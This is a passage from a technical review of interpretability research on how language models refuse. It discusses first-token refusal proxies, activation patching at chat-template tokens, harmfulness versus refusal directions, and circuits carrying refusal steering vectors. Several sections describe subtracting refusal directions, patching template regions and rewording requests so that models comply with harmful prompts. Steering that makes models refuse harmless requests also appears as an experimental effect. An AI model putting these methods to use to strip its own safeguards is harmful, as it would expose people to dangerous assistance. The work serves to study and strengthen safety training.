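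*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) scores longer openings by summing the probabilities of whole phrases from a list that includes "I cannot" and "I'm not able". This separates "I cannot" from "I can help", which share a first token. However, the model has to process each phrase, and any refusal outside the list still counts as no refusal.

### Checking that the token stands for refusal

An analyst can measure how good a proxy an opening token is by generating full responses and counting how they begin. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues did this in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), using questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They removed the multiple-choice options, sampled eight or ten answers to each question, and counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot".

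| Model | Proxy token | Share of refusals that begin with it | Share of other responses that begin with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | "I" | 99.5% of 3,713 | 1.7% of 32,967 |
| Qwen3-8B | "I" or "As" | 94.4% of 375 | 0.8% of 28,969 |

Both proxies are good at telling a typical refusal from a typical answer, but refusals were rare in this dataset, so the small percentages in the last column represent many responses. Based on the counts, about 87% of the Llama responses that began with "I" were refusals, compared with only about 60% of the Qwen responses that began with "I" or "As".

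The labels are also biased towards the proxy. Phrase matching finds refusals worded with "I", so it would probably label a refusal such as "That information could be dangerous" as an ordinary answer. The absence of the proxy token would then be scored as correct. A judge that labels responses by meaning would make the check stricter.

The same counts help choose a compliance token. Llama most often opened non-refusals with "The" (31.2%) and "To" (28.2%). "Sure" suits requests to write or do something, but would be a poor choice for factual questions like these.

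Longer proxies need checking as well. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) used the log-probability of "I can't" as a proxy for refusal in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and had a language model label refusals from the full responses. They fitted a regression to predict the log-probability from internal features. The cut-off that best separated refused from answered harmful prompts was a predicted value of −27.95, a probability of less than one in a trillion. They explain that the phrase is improbable even on prompts the model refuses. Such a score might still rank prompts usefully, but it is not the probability of a refusal.

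### How the answer format changes the score

Epifantsev and colleagues also restored the answer options to 154 questions that Llama refused in most open-ended samples but answered correctly as multiple choice. Without an instruction about format, the probability of "I" at the last prompt token was about 0.5. Telling the model to reply with only a letter cut it to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. The effect held across three wordings of the instruction, and it made no difference whether the instruction was in the system prompt or the user's message.

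The low score is accurate, since the model goes on to answer. But the instruction leaves only four acceptable first tokens, and none of them begins a refusal. If an analyst paired open-ended harmful questions with multiple-choice harmless ones, patching would find components that produce answer letters along with any that produce refusals. Both prompts in a pair should therefore ask for the same kind of answer.

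An intermediate layer gave a similar result. At layer 11 of Llama, the cosine similarity between the activations and the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 for the open-ended questions and about 0.035 for the multiple-choice versions, close to the 0.03 of harmless prompts. The multiple-choice format therefore affected more than the final ranking of words. These activations were measured at position −5, the end-of-turn marker, so the change was already present before the last prompt token. In Qwen3-8B the difference was much smaller, and both values were near zero.

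### Using a direction as the target

A projection can also serve as the target of a gradient. In *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, a write-up of a short research project on Gemma-2-2b-it, the researchers took the refusal direction from layer 15 at the last token of the chat template and used the projection onto it at the same layer and position as their metric. They then looked for the changes at layer 5 that would raise this projection most.

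The gradient of the metric at layer 5 gives one vector for every prompt token:

$$g_i = \nabla_{x_i^{(5)}}\, \hat r^{\top} x_T^{(15)}.$$

The readout is at a single position, but earlier tokens also receive gradients because attention between layers 5 and 15 can carry information from them to the last token.

To interpret these vectors, the researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separately trained network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature $j$ has a direction $d_j$, and many features have a recognisable meaning. The score of a feature is its alignment with the gradient, added up over the prompt:

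$$s_j = \sum_i d_j^{\top} g_i.$$

They wrote three prompts that the model normally answers but that are near the border between compliance and refusal. For "Develop a strategy for hugging a person", the top features concerned sexual content, sexual violence and domination, while the features with the most negative scores included social gestures, farewells and greetings. For a question about a laboratory experiment with new bacteria, the top features included death and infectious disease. For a question about getting a client to transfer money, the top features concerned scams, secrecy and fakes.

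The researchers then added individual features at layer 5, only at the prompt tokens, and let the model generate a response. The model refused, and the reasons it gave matched the feature. With the infectious disease feature, it declined to help with "a potentially dangerous pathogen". With the scam feature, it refused to explain how to scam people, though the user had not asked about scams. Randomly chosen features had a smaller effect on the projection. The generated text shows that the features change the behaviour as well as the metric used to select them.

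This is good evidence that the features can cause refusal, but weaker evidence about what normally causes the model to refuse. Unlike an attribution patching score, $s_j$ doesn't include how active a feature is on the prompt, so a feature can score highly without contributing to the model's ordinary answer. The choice of layer 5 was arbitrary, three handwritten prompts are a small sample, and the sum over tokens doesn't show which word mattered. The researchers also suspect that the method would work less well on prompts the model already refuses, because the projection may be saturated there.

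A projection target depends on having the right direction. If the direction mostly tracks harmful subject matter, the circuit will too. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), which uses projections as EAP-IG targets, calls its results "reconstruction" circuits because they may not reflect how refusal forms from the input. One clear advantage of a projection target is that with a readout at layer 15, later components cannot affect the score, so components that merely turn a decision into words cannot dominate the circuit.

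### Why late layers score highly

When the readout is the next-token prediction, patching late layers at the readout position gives high scores almost automatically. The logits at position $T$ depend only on the final residual stream there, so replacing that vector with its value from another run replaces the output:

$$x_T^{(L+1)} \leftarrow x_T'^{(L+1)} \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \mathrm{logits}_T = \mathrm{logits}'_T.$$

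Patching the last layer's output at the last prompt token recovers 100% of the difference between the runs, whatever the behaviour is. The same patch from a prompt that asks for a fairy tale would make the model begin "Once", but this would not show that storytelling happens in the last layer. The effect usually stays high just below the top of the model, because only a few layers remain to alter the patched vector.

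A high score at a late layer thus shows that the information has reached the last prompt token by that layer, but gives little evidence of where the model computed it. The earliest layer at which the patch succeeds is more informative, as is a grid of patching results across layers and positions. Such a grid exists for refusal in Llama-2. If patching an earlier token works at layer 10 and patching the last prompt token works only from layer 15, the information probably moved from the earlier token to the last one between those layers.

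Individual heads and MLPs have the same problem, because late components can write directly to the logits of the opening words. When choosing a refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues reject candidates from the last 20% of layers, since removing a direction there might simply stop the model from producing "I".

Epifantsev and colleagues' test of attention heads shows how hard such results can be to interpret. They ranked heads in Llama by how strongly each directly raised the logits of the four answer letters. The heads they disabled were in roughly layers 24 to 31 of 32. Disabling ten of them lowered the probability of the correct letter from about 0.77 to 0.65 and raised the probability of "I" from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads from the same layers had little effect. The researchers conclude that selecting an answer competes with refusal.

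Some of that rise may occur simply because probabilities sum to 1, so lowering the probability of the letters raises the total for all other tokens. If the letters' combined probability fell from 98% to 88%, the remaining share would grow from 2% to 12%. Split in the same proportions as before, that share would make every other token six times as likely, even with no specific effect on refusal. Random heads don't control for this, because they don't support the letters. Comparing "I" with other non-letter openings, such as "The", would show whether refusal gained more than its proportional share.

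Patching at earlier tokens can give quite different results. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) compares the final prompt token with the token just after the harmful phrase and reports that refusal is "most actively constructed" at the earlier one. An analysis that patches only the last prompt token would miss that stage.

### What a restriction to certain layers leaves out

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* shows how the bias can affect a whole circuit. The study fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse in three ways: by imitating example responses, by imitating responses that include safety reasoning, and by preference optimisation. It patched the residual stream one layer at a time on 256 harmful and harmless prompt pairs and measured the first-token logit difference. It then searched for important heads and MLPs only in the five layers with the largest effects on this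 difference.

The effects peaked in late layers in all three models, so the components were in late layers too. In Llama, which has 32 layers, the strongest component was a head at layer 30 after plain imitation, and the MLP at layer 31 after training with reasoning. The paper describes a shift from attention heads towards MLPs as the training method changes. That may well be right for the last few layers, but the search could not have found a head at layer 12 that detects harmful requests. The paper justifies restricting the search to late layers by arguing that early layers encode harmfulness, while late ones carry out the refusal. This is a reasonable choice for studying how a refusal is expressed, but it leaves the decision to refuse largely outside the circuit.

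The paper's steering results fit this reading. Besides the layers with the largest patching effects, it steered at the layers where the refusal direction was largest relative to the activations, which were mostly earlier. The first two rows show the rate of successful attacks on Gemma after training with reasoning, and the last two show Qwen after plain imitation:

| Model and steered layers | No steering | With steering |
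|---|---|---|
| Gemma, largest direction | 36.0% | 17.2% |
| Gemma, largest patching effect | 38.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen, largest direction | 32.8% | 15.6% |
| Qwen, largest patching effect | 31.2% | 29.6% |

The Gemma rows use a steering strength of 20 and the Qwen rows a strength of 10. At 20, Qwen's attack rate fell further, but steering at the layers with the largest direction also cut its accuracy on a knowledge test from 59% to 30%, so damage to the model probably caused some of the further fall. Steering also differs from patching, and steering at an early layer has more layers in which to take effect. Still, the layers that patching ranked highest were clearly not the best places to change the behaviour.

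The intervention position in this study is less clear. The patching equations index activations by layer but not by token position, although the steering equation includes a position. The study probably didn't patch every position at once, because the rest of the computation would then follow the other prompt, giving a full effect at every layer. In Llama, the reported effects fall to a low point at layer 12 and then rise, which is consistent with patching the last prompt token. However, most of the models show positive effects at the first layer, where identical template tokens should carry almost no information about the request. Anyone trying to reproduce the circuit would need to establish the patching position first.

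After training with reasoning, Gemma and Qwen begin their responses with a marker that opens the reasoning, and the study removes the reasoning before classifying the responses. If the study measures the logit difference at the last prompt token, it compares two words that neither model would write there. The distinctive circuit that the paper reports for this training method may then partly reflect where the logit difference was measured.

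### Signs that the score has failed

Unusual openings are the most common problem. Howard and colleagues built a list of refusal openings for each of their seven models, partly from the model's own refusals. The lists still missed 20.3% of refusals by Qwen2.5 and 2.5% by Llama-3.1. Most of the missed responses began with deflection, pushback or unfamiliar wording. A single token such as "I" would catch some of these, but it would also count "I can help with that".

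The way models open refusals also changes over time. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 3,200 responses to harmful prompts from 16 models in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the figure was 0 to 4%. Open models vary even within a family. Qwen3-8B apologised in 14% of its refusals, compared with 61% for Qwen3-32B. A "Sorry" score would therefore make the larger model look more inclined to refuse even if both refused equally often.

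Models that answer straight away refuse after a polite start much less often than reasoning models, which normally open affirmatively whatever they do later. A first-token score also can't detect the shallow alignment that *Any-Depth Alignment* tries to repair, because that weakness appears only after a harmful answer has begun.

The opposite error occurs when a response apologises and then complies. Li and colleagues found that what models announce often differs from what they do, so they classified each response by whether it carried out the request. An analyst can apply the same standard to a few hundred full responses and compare the results with the first-token scores. The sample should include responses written under the intervention, because a proxy that works on the normal model can fail once the model is altered. When *Beyond Shallow Alignment* steered one attention head in Llama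 strongly towards refusal, the model wrote "I" over and over, which a first-token score would have counted as a near-certain refusal.

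## Chat-template tokens and the evidence that refusal forms there

Patching the last prompt token doesn't show which earlier tokens supplied the information behind a refusal. Several studies find that much of the refusal signal forms at, or passes through, the template tokens just before the last prompt token (positions 12 to 15 in the numbered example).

### An unexpected signal at a bracket

The first hint came in 2023 from a small patching study of Llama-2-7b-chat. The researchers wrote 32 requests of the form "Tell me how to make a …", half naming a harmful object, such as a bomb or a virus, and half naming a harmless one, such as a pie or a teddy bear. They copied the residual stream from a harmful run into a harmless run, one layer and position at a time, and measured the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure".

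Two of the strong effects were unsurprising. Patching the object's position in early layers effectively turns "pie" into "bomb" before the model has processed the word much, and patching the last prompt token in late layers replaces the output. The third was at the "[" that opens Llama-2's closing instruction tag, in layers 5 to 15. The bracket is identical in every prompt, so the difference must have reached that position from the object through attention.

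The researchers then patched the bracket at layer 9 while the model generated a response. The model refused, but its refusal was still about a pie. The patch had transferred something like "this request is harmful" but not the subject of the harmful request, a bomb.

Most of the effect came from attention heads in layers 5 to 10, and six heads stood out. Patching only these six at the bracket partly restored refusal, and doubling their contributions produced explicit refusals of harmless requests. However, the model still strongly refused harmful requests when the same heads were suppressed. The six heads are therefore sufficient to induce refusal, at least when amplified, but not necessary for it.

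This is probably because other parts of the model can also trigger refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner et al., 2025) supports this by identifying several refusal directions that work independently of one another. A circuit made of the six heads could therefore do well in a denoising test and fail a noising one. Subtracting the heads' average refusal signal from the residual stream at the bracket did suppress refusal, perhaps because this also cancels similar signals written by other heads.

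In one follow-up, the researchers removed the patch but kept the earlier conversation, in which the model had refused to explain how to make a pie. When the user objected that pies are harmless, the model apologised, declined to describe a high-calorie pie, and then gave tips for a healthy one. Once a refusal is in the text, the model can continue it without the patch.

This was a preliminary study of one model, one sentence frame and one kind of harm. The researchers did try other prompt templates and found four refusal heads that appeared in all of them, so the result doesn't depend on one template's wording.

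### Which region the last token reads

Leong and colleagues tested the idea more widely, on two Gemma-2 models, Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B, Llama-3.2 3B and Mistral 7B. In what they call *template-anchored safety alignment*, a model's decision to refuse relies too heavily on information gathered in the template region. They paired harmful and harmless prompts of equal length, which let them compare the two position by position.

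Their first measure is the *attention shift*. For each attention head, let $\alpha_R$ be the total attention that the last prompt token pays to region $R$, averaged over prompts. The shift is

$$\delta_R = \alpha_R^{\text{harmful}} - \alpha_R^{\text{harmless}}.$$

A positive value means that the head attends more to the region when the request is harmful. The distribution of shifts had a long positive tail for the template region and a long negative tail for the instruction, so some heads attended much more to the template and some much less to the instruction when the request was harmful. One head in layer 17 of Llama-3 8B attended to the word "tea" in a harmless request, but to "assistant" in the template when the request was harmful.

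This measure is weak evidence on its own. A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so attention that leaves the instruction has to go somewhere. The average shifts for two of the models show that it need not go to the template:

| Region | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens before the instruction | +0.153 | +0.005 |
| of which the very first token | +0.150 | +0.0003 |
| Instruction | −0.178 | −0.050 |
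| Template region | +0.025 | +0.045 |

In Llama-3, about 90% of the attention that left the instruction went to the template. In Llama-2, 84% of it went to the first token of the prompt, which comes before the request and so contains no information about it. Heads often attend to the first token when no other token is useful to them, a pattern known as an *attention sink*. Llama-2 is also the model with the strong signal at the bracket, so averaging over all heads can obscure a few important ones.

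In a second, causal experiment, Leong and colleagues patched the information that attention heads read from earlier positions. Each head takes an attention-weighted sum of vectors called *values* from those positions. They ran the harmful prompt and replaced the values from one region at a time with those from the harmless partner. They did not patch the last prompt token, because that would have altered the score directly. They ranked the heads by the effect of patching both regions together, then patched each region in more and more heads, starting with the most important.

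To avoid generating a response after every patch, they scored the results with a *compliance probe*. Like the refusal direction, it is a difference of means, but it points from harmful to harmless prompts and comes from the last layer at the last prompt token:

$$d = \mu_{\text{harmless}} - \mu_{\text{harmful}}, \qquad m(x) = d^{\top} x_T^{(L)}.$$

In cross-validation, the probe classified 98.7% of prompts correctly on average. To compare models, the researchers divided the effect of each patch by the gap between the two unpatched runs. Written so that 0 means no effect and 1 means a complete change to the harmless score, the *normalised indirect effect* is

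$$\mathrm{NIE} = \frac{m(\text{harmful, patched}) - m(\text{harmful})}{m(\text{harmless}) - m(\text{harmful})}.$$

Suppose the harmful prompt scores −4 and the harmless one 6. If patching the template region raises the harmful prompt's score to 4, the normalised effect is 8/10, or 0.8. If patching the instruction raises it only to −3, the effect is 0.1. In the actual experiments, patching the template region in a few heads also had a large effect, while patching the instruction had little. In most of the models, the gap remained wide as more heads were patched.

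Patching the template region has a larger effect partly because patching the instruction's values leaves the template tokens with everything they have already taken from the harmful request, and the last token can still get it from them. When the template's values are patched instead, the last token can still attend directly to the harmful request in the instruction, yet its score moves towards compliance. The last token therefore seems to get most of its safety-related information from the template tokens and little directly from the instruction.

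The instruction still matters, because everything the template tokens contain about the request comes from it. Overwriting the residual stream at the harmful word in an early layer would also change the template tokens, and in the 2023 study that patch had a strong effect.

The probe's 98.7% accuracy is for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, not refused prompts from answered ones. A patch could therefore shift the probe's score by changing the model's representation of how harmful the request is, with less effect on what the model writes. But interventions on the template region during generation also support the finding, because they made the models comply with many more harmful requests.

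### Judging harm and choosing a response

On ordinary prompts, the model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, so a signal that separates the two groups could represent either harmfulness or refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished harmfulness from refusal by also including harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

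They compared the last instruction token with the last prompt token (positions 11 and 16 in the numbered example). At each position, they found one cluster of activations for harmful prompts the model refused and another for harmless prompts it answered. They then checked which cluster the model's mistakes were closer to, meaning the harmful prompts it answered and the harmless prompts it refused.

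| Prompts | Closer cluster at the last instruction token | Closer cluster at the last prompt token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | refused harmful | answered harmless |
| Harmless but refused | answered harmless | refused harmful |

The activations at the last instruction token grouped by whether the instruction was harmful, regardless of how the model responded, while those at the last prompt token grouped by the response. Zhao and colleagues describe these as tendencies, so individual prompts can be exceptions.

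The result at the last instruction token is more informative than the one at the last prompt token. In late layers, the activation at the last prompt token determines the first word of the response, so we would expect refusals and answers to separate there. Prompts do not have to be grouped by harm at the last instruction token. A model that reacted only to alarming words would group a harmless question about killing a computer process with the harmful prompts. The researchers also examined neighbouring tokens and found the grouping by harm only at the last instruction token.

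The same data yield a harmfulness direction, which is the difference between the harmful and harmless clusters at the last instruction token, and a refusal direction, which comes from the last prompt token. Zhao and colleagues report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between them in Llama-2. Adding either direction made Qwen2, Llama-2 and Llama-3 refuse harmless requests, so an ordinary steering test can't distinguish them.

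The *reply inversion* test places the request inside the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model has to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. This reverses the usual pattern, because a harmful request now calls for an agreeable word and a harmless one for a negative word.

| Request in the question | Usual answer | After steering with the harmfulness direction | After adding the refusal direction |
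|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" |

Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer about harm in both cases. Adding the refusal direction made the model answer "No" for both requests, even though "No" here means that making a bomb is harmless. The refusal direction therefore seems to push the model towards a negative reply rather than make it represent the request as harmful.

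One reader objected that answering "No" is not a refusal, because the model has answered the question. On this view, the refusal direction failed to cause a refusal in this test, which weakens the claim that it controls refusal. The researchers replied that the direction is named for what it does in ordinary use. They said it makes the model produce words that mean refusal, and that the exact words depend on the context. They accepted that this might be shallower than a decision to decline. The reader also asked what would happen without the instruction to answer "No" or "Certainly". The researchers expected a mixture of refusals and answers resembling "No", but they had not tested this.

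The two directions still differ, since only one of them reversed the answer about harm in the cake example. But the objection limits what "refusal" can mean at the last prompt token. A direction that only favours stock refusal phrases would do well on the phrase matching that Arditi and colleagues use, and a circuit that only favours such phrases could do equally well on a first-token score. Running the circuit on a few yes-or-no questions would help show whether it declines requests or only favours negative openings.

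### Do the template tokens decide or pass information on?

The three studies are consistent with the following sequence. The model represents the request as harmful or harmless, which can be detected at the last instruction token. This information moves into the template tokens in the early and middle layers, and by the last prompt token it has been converted into a choice of how to respond. Leong and colleagues also patched the residual stream at single template positions and found strong effects before the last position, mainly in the middle layers, as this sequence would predict.

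Refusal may instead be determined by the end of the instruction, with the template tokens only storing the result and relaying it to the last token. The value-patching experiment can't rule this out, because interrupting the template tokens would have the same effect on the score whether they compute the result or only relay it.

One case study by Leong and colleagues seems to favour the relay reading. They added a closing quotation mark to a harmful and a harmless request and patched Gemma-2 2B. Patching at the quotation mark had strong effects in the middle layers, much like patching at a template token. They suggest that models tend to store information at tokens with little meaning of their own, such as punctuation. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* likewise found that refusal was constructed most actively at the token just after the harmful phrase. If ordinary tokens can play this role,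 the important factors may be that a token comes after the harmful words and has little content of its own.

The misclassified prompts are evidence against the idea that the template tokens only pass on what the last instruction token contained. If they did, prompts should group the same way at both positions, but they group by harm at the first and by response at the second. The 2023 study also shows that the transfer is selective, since the bracket carried information about harm but not about the bomb. Most plausibly, the template tokens both carry information and help turn it into a response, although the evidence doesn't show how much of this happens at the last prompt token.

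There is some evidence that the assistant header has a special role. *Any-Depth Alignment* tracked features linked to refusal in Gemma-2 using a *transcoder*, a network trained to describe a model's computation in terms of a few features. In the example shown, these features were almost inactive throughout a harmful response but became active when the researchers inserted the assistant header partway through, especially at the word "model" and the line break after it. The header didn't follow a user's request here, so its effect doesn't depend on its usual place in the prompt. But this is a single example, and other inserted tokens might have a similar effect.

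#### Newer models and partial replications

Leong et al. and Zhao et al. tested models from 2023 and 2024, and those in the region-patching experiment have at most 9 billion parameters. Later work supports parts of the account, but no result replicates all of it.

Chua and colleagues extracted the harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and the refusal direction at a post-instruction token in five model families: Llama-3.1, Qwen-2.5, Mistral, Phi-3 and Gemma-2. The two directions were most clearly separated in Llama and Gemma, and more entangled in Mistral and Qwen. The separation also depended on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions were most similar around layer 12 and most clearly separated in layers 20 to 28.

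This supports the earlier finding less than it might appear to. The five-family comparison uses one layer per model, chosen with a score that rewards low similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions. The results for Qwen are also hard to reconcile with a separate analysis, which put the similarity at only 0.05 to 0.17 in most layers. More fundamentally, both directions come from the same contrast between harmful and harmless prompts, taken at different tokens. A model might represent one concept differently at two positions, so a low similarity doesn't by itself show that there are two concepts. The misclassified prompts used by Zhao and colleagues are better evidence that there are two.

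Some of Chua and colleagues' results also challenge the simple sequence. When harmful requests were reworded to get past Llama-3.1-8B's safety training, the harmfulness signal was weak and the refusal signal was strong, yet the model complied. The refusal signal at the end of the prompt therefore doesn't fully record the choice of response. Either other signals can override it, or the direction measures something other than the decision on these unusual prompts.

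In reasoning models, refusal seems to form near the end of the prompt, but the evidence does not clearly place it in the template tokens. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, trained probes at 20 evenly spaced points in the prompt to predict whether the final responses of Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B would be refusals. The probes did poorly over most of the prompt and much better near its end. This also held among harmful prompts alone and among harmless prompts alone, so the probes were not merely separating harmful prompts from harmless ones.

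However, Ri and colleagues removed the template tokens from this analysis because those tokens are the same for every input. Their activations still vary with the request, so removing them may have discarded the positions of most interest. The rise could reflect the end of the instruction, where the model has processed the whole request. The evidence is also only correlational.

Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026), in *Question, Then Affirm*, provide causal evidence from a larger and newer model, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, though they tested only seven cases. Patching the whole region from the final punctuation mark to the end of the prompt removed refusal in all seven. Patching only the last position removed it in four or five, and patching only the punctuation mark removed it in none. One likely reason the last position alone was less effective is that response tokens can attend to the whole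 region, so patching one position may alter the first word but leave the rest of what later tokens attend to unchanged. The punctuation result doesn't rule out a judgement of harm at that position, because the patches were in late layers and later tokens could have copied the judgement in earlier ones.

### Patching by region

For an analyst, this evidence favours patching groups of tokens before single ones, since several template tokens may carry the same signal. A useful first division of the numbered example is:

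| Region | Positions | Question that patching can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction, except its last token | 6–10 | Does the effect depend on the content of the request? |
| Last instruction token | 11 | Does a summary of the request at this token matter? |
| Template tokens before the last | 12–15 | Do these tokens carry or transform the signal? |
| Last prompt token | 16 | Has the signal reached the position that predicts the first word? |
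| Last instruction token and all template tokens | 11–16 | Do several positions hold copies of the same signal? |

If position 11 and positions 12 to 15 each have little effect alone but a large effect together, the signal is probably present in both. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) uses a similar design for a different behaviour, patching the tokens of a question, then filler tokens such as line breaks, then both groups together. It also estimates uncertainty by resampling the prompts 1,000 times, which is sensible when a region's effect may come from a few unusual requests.

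The type of patch also determines which effect is measured. Overwriting the residual stream at positions 6 to 10 in an early layer also changes what positions 11 to 16 later read from them, so it measures the instruction's total effect. Replacing only the values that the last token reads, as Leong and colleagues did, measures each region's direct effect on that token. An instruction can have a large effect in the first test and almost none in the second without contradiction. The description "we patched the instruction" doesn't specify which test was run.

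Prompts should be aligned from the end, which the 2023 study did by padding on the left. This alignment is enough for patching the template region and the last instruction token, but patching inside the instruction also requires requests of equal length and similar structure. Otherwise the activation at a verb in one request may replace the activation at half of a noun in the other. Equal lengths also prevent differences caused by each token's distance from the start.

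The last instruction token needs separate analysis because it appears to represent something different from the tokens after it. Grouping it with the template tokens would mix information about harmfulness with the choice of response, while grouping it with a long instruction could hide its effect among tokens that contribute little. Every request should also end with the same punctuation mark. If the harmful requests end in a full stop and the harmless ones in a question mark, a patch at that token changes the punctuation as well as the harmfulness.

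Finally, the choice of prompt pairs determines whether the circuit concerns harm or refusal. A harmful request that the model refuses and a harmless one that it answers differ in both. Pairing two harmless requests, one refused and one answered, keeps the actual harm constant. If Zhao and colleagues are right, patching the last instruction token should then have less effect than it does with an ordinary pair, while patching the template region should still change the response. Such pairs are harder to collect because well-trained models rarely refuse harmless requests, but even a few dozen would be a useful check on a circuit found with ordinary pairs.

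## Measuring across generated tokens

Patching at the last prompt token or in the template region can explain how a response begins. But a refusal spans the whole response, and the components that make a model write the opening "I" may not be the ones that keep it refusing for the next three sentences. To find the components that sustain the refusal, the analyst needs a score at each generated token and a way to combine the scores into one number per component.

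### Comparing two runs on the same text

Cheng and colleagues do this for refusal by comparing a steered run of the model with an unsteered one. They add a refusal vector at one layer to make the model refuse harmless requests, or subtract it to make the model comply with harmful ones. Both runs receive the same tokens and differ only in their activations from the steering layer onwards, so they can be compared position by position without matched prompts of equal length.

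The steered model first generates a response using greedy decoding. The analyst then feeds this response token by token to both the steered and the unsteered model, and records each model's most likely next token at each step. For example, the request might be "How do I bake bread?" and the steered response "I cannot help with that".

| Text so far (invented data) | Steered model prefers | Unsteered model prefers | Score this position? |
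|---|---|---|---|
| prompt only | "I" | "Here" | yes |
| + "I" | "cannot" | "'d" | yes |
| + "cannot" | "help" | "help" | no |
| + "help" | "with" | "with" | no |
| + "with" | "that" | "baking" | yes |

The metric at response position $i$ is the logit difference between the two preferred tokens:

$$m_i = \mathrm{logit}_i(y_i) - \mathrm{logit}_i(y_i^{*}),$$

where $y_i$ is the steered model's choice and $y_i^{*}$ the unsteered model's choice after the same text. The pair of tokens changes from row to row. After "I", for instance, it is "cannot" and "'d", which would begin "I'd be happy to help". Where both models prefer the same token, the metric is zero whatever happens inside the model, so Cheng and colleagues mask those positions out.

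EAP-IG then estimates how far each edge would move the unsteered run towards the steered token if the edge carried its steered value. Let $H$ be the unsteered residual stream at the steering layer and $S$ the steering vector repeated at every position. Let $z_{u,j}$ and $z'_{u,j}$ be the output of component $u$ at position $j$ without and with steering. The score of an edge for the prediction at response position $i$ is

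$$\mathrm{score}_i(u,v) = \sum_{j} (z'_{u,j} - z_{u,j})^{\top}\, \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_{v,j}\, m_i\!\left(H + \tfrac{k}{K}S\right).$$

Cheng and colleagues use $K = 10$, so they take the gradient at ten steering strengths. The sum over $j$ covers every position where the edge can influence the prediction, including those in the prompt.

The last step is to average over the set $P$ of positions where the two models disagree:

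$$\mathrm{score}(u,v) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} \mathrm{score}_i(u,v), \qquad P = \{\, i : y_i \neq y_i^{*} \,\}.$$

The researchers also average over responses, keeping only the prompts where steering changed the outcome. They measure movement towards the steered behaviour by forcing the steered response, and movement back by forcing the unsteered one. Running both comparisons on harmful and harmless requests gives four datasets.

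Teacher forcing saves a great deal of compute, because one forward pass over a finished response gives predictions at all its positions. Gradients add, so one backward pass on the sum of the $m_i$ gives each edge's total score. But that pass doesn't show how much each readout position contributed to the score, so comparing early and late tokens requires separate backward passes.

### The circuits that carry steering

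To test a circuit, Cheng and colleagues steer the model while holding every edge outside the circuit at its unsteered value. They measure faithfulness with the same averaged logit difference and accept a circuit at a faithfulness of 0.85.

| Model | Steering layer | Edges from that layer onwards | Edges in the circuit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 15 | 8,790 | 900 | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12 | 124,441 | 13,500 | 11% |
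| Qwen3 8B | 20 | 195,865 | 16,100 | 8% |

The edges left out of a circuit recovered almost none of the effect on their own. This is good evidence that a fairly small part of the network carries the steering effect across a response, at least on forced text. The shares refer to the later part of each model, because earlier edges have the same values in both runs.

For Gemma and Llama, the researchers repeated the analysis with two other steering vectors. They trained one to make refusals or compliant answers more probable, and the other to favour one kind of response over its opposite. The three vectors point in fairly different directions (cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42), but their circuits overlapped by roughly 90% or more. A circuit found with one vector recovered most of the effect of another, while random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10%.

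The overlap measure can give high scores when the circuits differ in size, because it divides the number of shared edges by the size of the smaller circuit. A small circuit inside a large one scores 100%. But circuits of equal size also overlapped strongly, and the swap between vectors is a separate test. The main limitation is that all three vectors were added at the same layer and pushed the model towards the same kinds of response. Cheng and colleagues did not test whether vectors added at another layer propagate differently.

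### Why a steering circuit may differ from natural refusal

These circuits describe how an added steering vector changes the output. On an ordinary harmful request, the model first has to detect the harm and move that information towards the end of the prompt. Much of this may happen in layers before the steering layer, where the method assigns no scores. In the 2023 study of Llama-2, for example, the heads that moved the signal of harm to the bracket were in layers 5 to 10.

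Attention may also play a different part in the two cases. Cheng and colleagues tested this during free generation. At each step, they ran the unsteered model, saved its attention weights and inserted them into the steered run, which then generated the next token. This prevented steering from changing which positions the heads attended to, but steering performance fell by only 8.83% on average. When they instead froze the values that the heads read from those positions, it fell by 64%.

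Steering adds the vector at every position, so there is little need to move the signal from other positions. An attention head that carries information forward from the instruction could therefore be essential for natural refusal but almost irrelevant in a steering circuit.

The circuits also include many edges that lead straight to the output. In Gemma, only 100 of the 8,790 edges end at the logits, but the paper's percentages imply that about 92 of those 100 are in the circuit. They make up a tenth of the circuit and a third of its 100 strongest edges. Some of the circuit therefore probably turns a signal into particular words, whatever the signal's source.

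The two kinds of refusal may still share their later stages. For the harmful requests, which make up half of the data, the researchers forced both the model's ordinary refusals and its steered answers. A direct test would be to disable the circuit's edges in an unsteered model and check whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

### What an average over positions can hide

The invented refusal about bread has three scored positions. Suppose that two edges have these effects on them:

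| Scored position (invented data) | Edge A | Edge B |
|---|---|---|
| "I" against "Here" | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| "cannot" against "'d" | 0.2 | 1.5 |
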